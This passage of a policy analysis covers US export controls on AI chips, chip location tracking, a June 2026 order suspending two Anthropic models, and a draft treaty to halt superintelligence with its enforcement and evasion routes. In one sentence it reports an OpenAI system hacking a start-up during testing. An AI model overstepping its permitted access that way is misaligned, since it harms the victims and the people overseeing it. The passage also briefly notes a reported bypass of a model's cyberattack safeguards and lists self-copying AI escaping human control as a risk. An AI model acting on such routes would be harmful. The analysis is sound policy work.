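The part on renting is legally the weakest. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, which the House passed in January 2026 but the Senate has not. Because BIS sought this power from Congress before claiming that it already had it, the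 rule invites a lawsuit. BIS can answer that the rule restricts the chips, which it clearly may control, and only makes the licence depend on how they are used. Similar arguments arise when a customer abroad uses an American AI model over the internet.

Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export chips "for" a Chinese company. BIS now also says this rule has always covered chips in another country whose main user is Chinese, which would mean that some of the Southeast Asian rental business was already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about earlier deals "contestable". Nvidia has warned cloud companies to keep Chinese clients to 49% of their business, which makes sense only if it takes BIS's claim seriously.

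The National Law Review found that the rule covers only exported chips, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent computing power from chips inside the United States.

### Tracking chips: unable or unwilling?

Officials could enforce these rules more easily if they knew where the chips were. One method is to have a chip answer a message from a computer at a known location and time the reply. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so that no other device can answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

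maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is therefore at most 600 km away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key. A chip that stops responding might be in China or broken, so somebody has to go and check. A chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents will pass the test, so tracking helps against smuggling but does not stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely.

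The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism that can show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Officials could choose timed replies, inspections at the customer's site or other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, when only random or very short-notice visits would stop an owner from moving chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors learned it from failures in Iraq.

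In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia had earlier said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

In November, MIT Technology Review published a different account by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so the account relies on the memory of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

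Nvidia's own conduct is stronger evidence. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and offered it to customers as an option. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House testimony, it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the tool, called Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Nvidia could evidently have required it a year earlier, when it chose to make it optional.

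The association's warning may still be honest, because a program that works for customers who install it willingly may fail against a smuggler who physically controls the server. Building a tamper-resistant version into every exported chip within a year is harder to engineer, and the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. But the claim that chips cannot be located is no longer a believable objection to the whole idea. The remaining disagreement is about cost, customers' trust and how much cheating to tolerate, which lawmakers can reasonably settle by voting.

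John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, said Nvidia was less opposed to legislation after the scandal than before it. In late November, Reuters reported that the Chip Security Act might become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass in December. The scandal had made adoption more likely, although the technology had changed little since the spring.

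### What the controls changed

Huang has long argued that the controls backfire. He says Chinese developers will depend on American technology if American companies can sell to China, and that otherwise Chinese rivals will get the customers and improve. According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), he has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. He valued that market at $50 billion. Nvidia has a financial interest in regaining it, but Rhodium reached a similar conclusion about Chinese toolmakers.

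The weak point in Huang's argument is the assumption that Beijing would let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington had agreed to license it. Beijing can protect its own chip industry whether or not the US restricts exports, so looser controls may create less dependence than Huang expects.

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies got around them by renting most of Johor's capacity and buying smuggled servers that came without a warranty or support from Nvidia. Companies with enough good domestic chips would have had little reason to do either. The low yields reported for Huawei's AI chips also suggest a shortage. The controls have therefore probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, though nobody outside the Chinese government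 can say how much less.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which it could buy legally because of a gap in the first rule. Its engineers wrote special software to make up for the chips' slower data exchange. Critics of the controls cite V3 as proof that scarcity makes developers more efficient. Supporters answer that it shows the harm done by a year of badly drafted limits, since the 2023 rule would have made the chips unavailable. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, lent the supporters' view some support in a 2024 interview, when he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

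Neither side can treat V3 as a fair test of the controls. Efficient software also helps a company with ten times as many chips, so a laboratory with few chips gains an advantage only until its rivals copy its methods. DeepSeek published its methods. A chip shortage does more harm after training, when millions of people want to use the model at once. The H20's fast memory made it well suited to serving those users, and Chinese companies could buy it freely for more than a year.

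The H200 licences make the effect of the controls even harder to measure. If Chinese models improve quickly in 2027, the improvement could come from smuggled, rented or licensed chips, or from Huawei's own. Officials have a precise number only for the licensed chips, of which they have approved 880,000, and they may not know how many of those are running.

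## A frontier model taken offline: the US export order of June 2026

American rules on AI chips restrict the hardware used to train and run models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directly restricted two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use them. Both are hosted models, which means that customers send requests over the internet to servers that run the model and never receive a copy of it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.

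### Eighteen days

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards because it was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending their own systems.

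On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the words "until further notice" and mentions criminal and civil penalties.

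The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone that night. Many people use such models indirectly, through an employer's software that sends requests on their behalf. To obey the letter and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would also have had to know who was using each of those programs.

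The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, presumably because officials could list its users by name. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change that list "at any time". On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

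### A letter instead of a rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually restricts an item by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and the public gets no chance to comment.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as a fairly regular way to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before a public rule is issued. Nvidia received one in 2025. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering everyone in the world who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

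He relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

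The second provision is a poor match for the letter, because Lutnick's restrictions applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian spy. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. A Russian spy can easily pose as a Canadian accountant online, and officials could cite this in their defence, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide control on almost any internet service.

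The first provision has a procedural problem. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether he had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer describes BIS's practice but does not settle whether section 4817 allows BIS to issue such a letter without the consultation and notice.

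### Is using a model an export?

If using a hosted model is not an export, following every procedure correctly would not have helped the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an order might control: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, because sending them abroad would look like any other export of technology. Showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco could be a deemed export. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only some of Anthropic's staff.

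A model's answers are harder to classify. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer that helped somebody build one might count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build. Most of the answers he blocked had not been generated yet.

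That leaves access, where the government had to contradict its own advice. BIS had addressed the subject in three published opinions:

- In 2009 it gave the advice that its later rule on rented chips contradicted, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations.
- In 2011 it extended that advice to deemed exports, as Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud* records.
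- In 2014 it considered programs that customers use on a remote server without downloading them, in an opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014).

Mayer Brown reads the three together as a consistent position that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies had built large businesses on this advice, and it was still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. BIS had also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release of it.

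The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which somebody asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access resembles a transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

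The comparison is inconclusive because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a program. That would be a reason to write a new rule, but it does little to show that the old one already covered access. The House evidently thought the law had a gap, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to fill it. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government over the order on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. This argument resembles the claim in the 1990s encryption cases that code is speech.

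Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the lawsuit "was never just about Legion". Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. The government has therefore never had to defend its reading of the law to a judge, and it could send another such letter at any time.

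### How far the order reached

The US government took two of the world's most capable models offline in one evening, without a vote in Congress or a team of inspectors. Only one company had to comply, and it controlled the weights and every customer's account. Compliance was easy to check because a foreigner could try to log in. The prosecutors who investigated Phil Zimmermann over his encryption program in the 1990s could not have stopped its spread with an order to one company, because thousands of people already had copies.

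The speed depended on Anthropic's willingness to comply. An administration official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the company had refused an earlier request to pause the release, so it did not obey the letter merely out of courtesy. It faced prosecution, held federal contracts and was preparing to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion. A secret laboratory run by a foreign state would have none of these reasons to obey.

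Lutnick did not forbid anyone to train a model, either. Anthropic could keep developing its next model, and customers could switch to its older Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop training, which happens before any customers could notice that a service has disappeared. Locking out foreign staff might slow a company's research, though. Rozenshtein warned that it could also exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

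Eighteen days was too short to learn much about whether such a ban can last. The official who spoke to Axios expected the restriction to end once the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic wanted its customers back, and officials also had reason to hurry, because a long shutdown could damage confidence in the American AI industry. European officials were already complaining that they depended on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A two-year ban would give foreign customers time to find other suppliers and give the company a much stronger reason to sue.

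### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then download them, run the model privately, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass copies on. If the government later finds a dangerous flaw, an order to the developer may remove the original file but not the copies. To have the same effect as its order to Anthropic, the government would need to act before publication, when it knows least about the model and the free-speech objection is strongest.

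American export rules mostly reflect this limit. They exempt published software, and the unenforced AI diffusion rule would have exempted published weights too. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule would also have exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model. Withholding those closed models would achieve little, since foreigners could already download a better one.

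The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exemption for published software, since Fable 5 was so widely available. This argument seems weak. Millions of people had used the model, but none could have run it after Anthropic switched off the servers.

A similar problem arises with models from other countries. Anthropic tested the technique in Amazon's report on several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said they produced the same results. If Anthropic is right, the order, like the earlier encryption rules, denied foreigners help that they could get from a company outside American control. The case for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger, because Anthropic itself says no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

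### Secrecy and the choice of Anthropic

Lutnick's letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and in it he did not explain what the danger was. Other developers therefore could not tell what might bring them a similar letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement.

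Many people also suspected that the order was revenge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge who reviewed the government's justification for those earlier measures wrote, "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security, but that it was "simply cartoonish" either way (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

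David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious flaw. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, he said, and used export controls only after the company refused. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had made its own assessment. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

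The treatment of OpenAI gives Sacks some support. That same month officials asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and it agreed but said that this should not become "the long-term default", according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic was therefore not the only company whose release officials tried to restrict, but it was the only one known to have refused and the only one to receive an order. Both facts fit Sacks's account, but they also fit the possibility that the government welcomed an excuse to act against Anthropic. Published criteria would have made it possible to tell which explanation was right.

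### What replaced the order

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. A developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before release so they could check for dangerous abilities, especially hacking. The order expressly created no compulsory licence, and Axios credits Sacks with keeping one out.

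After June, a developer had to wonder what would happen if it declined the review. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review really is. Kessler partly answered that question in July, when he told the committee that any developer tempted to skip the procedure now knows the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and report serious flaws quickly. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws. The draft has four measures:

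1. how much a flaw lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to use;
4. how easily other people could find it.

The June flaw, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first measure. But Anthropic helped create the scale, and officials have not agreed to a score below which they would take no action against a model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical limits for the models that worry it, so every developer would know in advance whether it needed a licence.

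HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic revised its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. This less conspicuous change may matter more if the government issues a similar order. With those records, a company could block foreigners and keep serving Americans. An order that cut off only foreigners would anger fewer voters and cost the company less, so officials might be readier to issue one and slower to lift it.

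In July, after an OpenAI system hacked a start-up during testing, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). Lieu had signed the letter to Lutnick. Anthropic had said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process. It disputed how Lutnick had used the power and whether Congress had given it to him.

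## A draft treaty against superintelligence and how it would be enforced

Unlike the export order of June 2026, a ban on superintelligence would have to stop the training of new models, and do so in every country with enough chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, have drafted a treaty to do this. They think AI companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades.

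Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that governments lack the political will to sign it, and they call its numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would start with only those two members and act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its status is a sensitive issue for China. The suggested solution is for Taiwan to declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty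 (NPT).

### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues limit compute instead, which engineers can estimate in advance. Anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended.

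| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the threshold at which the ban begins, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold. People could keep using those models, partly because the weights of many are already public.

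Suppose a university wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. It must first submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors then come to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

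The United States and China could therefore each block the other's medium-sized projects for any reason. The technical body may exempt safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but either council member can also veto an exemption.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft, any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Chips in separate machines count as one group if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job.

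The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Working on 8-bit numbers at half its top speed, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶:

time to reach 10²² FLOP = 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

At that speed, the same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner who stayed just within the chip limit could therefore cross the monitoring threshold in about a week, but a forbidden training run would be impractically slow. The limit on retraining older models is easier to break, because the same chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks without inspectors seeing them.

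Governments would have 120 days to find all their covered clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them over the internet.

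Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and reach about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year, ten times the compute used to train V3. One such site might do little harm with 2025 methods. But governments would have to search for sites this small, and it is doubtful that they would find them. Smuggled chips may also be missing from the records they would use.

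New chips are easier to track because so few companies supply the industry. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's own chip industry complicates this, though Chinese factories would fall under the same rules if China signed.

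Members could normally buy chips from one another. They would need the consent of the whole council to buy chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, which the draft allows, or to train a new model, which it mostly forbids. Inspectors would need to tell the two apart without reading everybody's data.

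| Task | Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, public reports | Ready for the largest |
| Find small clusters | Sales records, compulsory reports, police work, informants | Doubtful at 1,000 chips and poor below 100 |
| Follow new chips | Inspectors in chip and memory factories | Feasible while there are few factories |
| Check use on site | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeating declared jobs | Inspectors and cameras are routine in nuclear plants, but methods for AI are at an early stage |
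| Check use remotely | Tamper-resistant devices in the chips | Two to five years of development |

With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one, so network traffic can help inspectors detect training. Inspectors could require slow cables between the chips, which would still let them serve customers but not train anything large. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then repeat some of the jobs and compare the results.

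The estimate for remote checks comes from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that also estimated chip smuggling. The center assumed an opponent as capable as a government but facing serious consequences if caught. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the following year, so they counted the full two to five years from late 2025. Less secure devices might take only months.

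Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still describes the field as one of prototypes and demonstrations, which would have to become strong enough to resist a government's attacks. (Peter Barnett helped write the draft treaty. The Barnett who argued that AI's future is already written is someone else.)

A government that signed soon would therefore have to rely on human inspectors in data centres. If the technical body decided that its methods were inadequate, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Inspectors can already do that with existing methods, but the country would lose all use of those chips. Governments could negotiate lighter inspections for military and intelligence sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

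### Research is harder to count

A limit on compute does little if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI;
- methods of training across many small, scattered clusters;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Research on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

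Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic for chipmaking, since factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone processors.

Each government would check on research by keeping in touch with people who work near the forbidden areas, and would penalise those who did forbidden research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Informants would get protection from reprisals and offers of asylum.

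How practical this is depends on how many people it must cover. The authors counted 2,708 contributors named in papers on six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Two governments could interview 5,000 people a year. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ around a million, and many millions of people know the basics.

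A ban would probably discourage most of the 5,000, who want legal, well-paid jobs and an audience for their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much weaker against a few people with ordinary computers and a new idea. An interviewer can notice that a well-known engineer has disappeared into a military institute, but cannot confirm that someone is not thinking about algorithms. Barnett adds that interviews would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

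The American precedents for a ban on publishing algorithms are mixed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person works outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule is constitutional. Such a ban would raise the same question, and appeals courts have since held that source code can be protected speech.

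The paper also cites the encryption controls, which it says held back private development and use of cryptography until 1996. But those controls covered only exports, so they are a poor precedent for restricting domestic research.

A more encouraging precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying AI researchers to do something else might work better than threatening them, and 5,000 generous salaries would cost little compared with a large data centre.

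A government could use a system for watching researchers to watch everyone. The authors accept this danger but think superintelligence is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling it. This argument is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

### From a complaint to an air strike

Enforcement would start when one government notifies another that it suspects cheating. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The accused must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

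However, the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The veto in the UN Security Council creates the same problem for complaints about biological weapons. Inspectors would still work in declared facilities, and both countries could still use spies and satellites. But challenge inspections, the draft's main way to check undeclared sites, would fail in the two countries that matter most. A rule that let inspections go ahead unless most members objected would be better, though it would need a larger council.

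If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The next step is what the draft calls "protective actions": cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, governments must first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A government that attacks must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

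A single member may strike without a prior vote if it has credible evidence, even against a country outside the treaty. The council reviews the strike afterwards, but because it works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The cited precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, both attacks on a country without nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in Nevada or Inner Mongolia is much harder to believe, because the country attacked could retaliate with nuclear missiles. Enforcement between the two main members would depend on each expecting the other to resume its own programme if it broke the treaty. The commentary mentions an alternative, built-in switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips, but the draft doesn't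 require them.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still be targeted afterwards. Scher and colleagues concede that they could not readily find a precedent for terms this strict. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips despite these terms, as North Korea kept its reactor when it left the NPT.

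### How a threshold wears away

If better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by *g* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ *g*ᵗ

Barnett cites estimates of *g* that run from 3 to 60. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the draft's limit. The time until someone could train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP is:

*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln *g*

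For *g* = 3, this is 4.605 ÷ 1.099, or about 4.2 years. For *g* = 60, it is 4.605 ÷ 4.094, or about 1.1 years. After twice that time, a week of computing on 16 unmonitored H100s would be enough.

The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but the permitted cluster size would have to fall with them. At the slower rate, the limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after a year and below two after two years. At the faster rate, a single H100 would exceed the limit within a year. Inspectors who struggle to find 1,000 chips would then have to find single chips, and eventually home computers.

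The range is wide because researchers measure efficiency in different ways, and nobody knows whether past rates will continue. Progress is also uneven. One study that Scher and colleagues cite found that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The estimates also come from years when everyone was free to experiment and publish, so the limits would last longer if the research ban worked even moderately well.

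Until governments sign, though, algorithmic progress continues at its full rate. If efficiency triples each year, then after a four-year delay 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to do what took 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. A compute threshold that looks strict in 2025 could therefore be too high by 2029.

### The closing window

Barnett asks whether governments that wanted to stop AI development later would still be able to. He lists 15 ways they could lose the option and judges how easily they could recover from each:

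| Difficulty of reversing | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training on scattered clusters; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
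| Reversible | Successful tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal of inspections; lack of credible penalties |

His broad category of dangerous models includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could greatly speed up the development of such models, and models that someone could modify to do either. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. Enforcers therefore have to watch a few large sites to stop a model from being trained, but almost every small site to stop it from being run.

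Deleting the model would not solve this. The weights of the largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and developers save many copies during training. Even an honest government could not prove to a rival that it had erased them all, whereas an inspector can confirm that a missile has been dismantled.

Three of the four reversible items are political. Voters and leaders can change their minds after an accident, but they cannot undo the discovery of an algorithm. A ban could therefore become more likely while becoming less possible, and a government that waited for public support might get it too late for a ban to work.

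These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he offers no measurements to support them. He also says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is a reason for caution, but it makes his argument hard to test, because people could have said the same in 2015 and could say it again in 2035. Joy's warning about molecular assemblers was hard to test in the same way.

Barnett's immediate proposals are less burdensome than a ban, so they are easier to defend under uncertainty. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report dangerous AI abilities and start exchanging information with China. Most of these measures would be useful even to a government that never adopted a ban.

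### A pause that gets harder to keep

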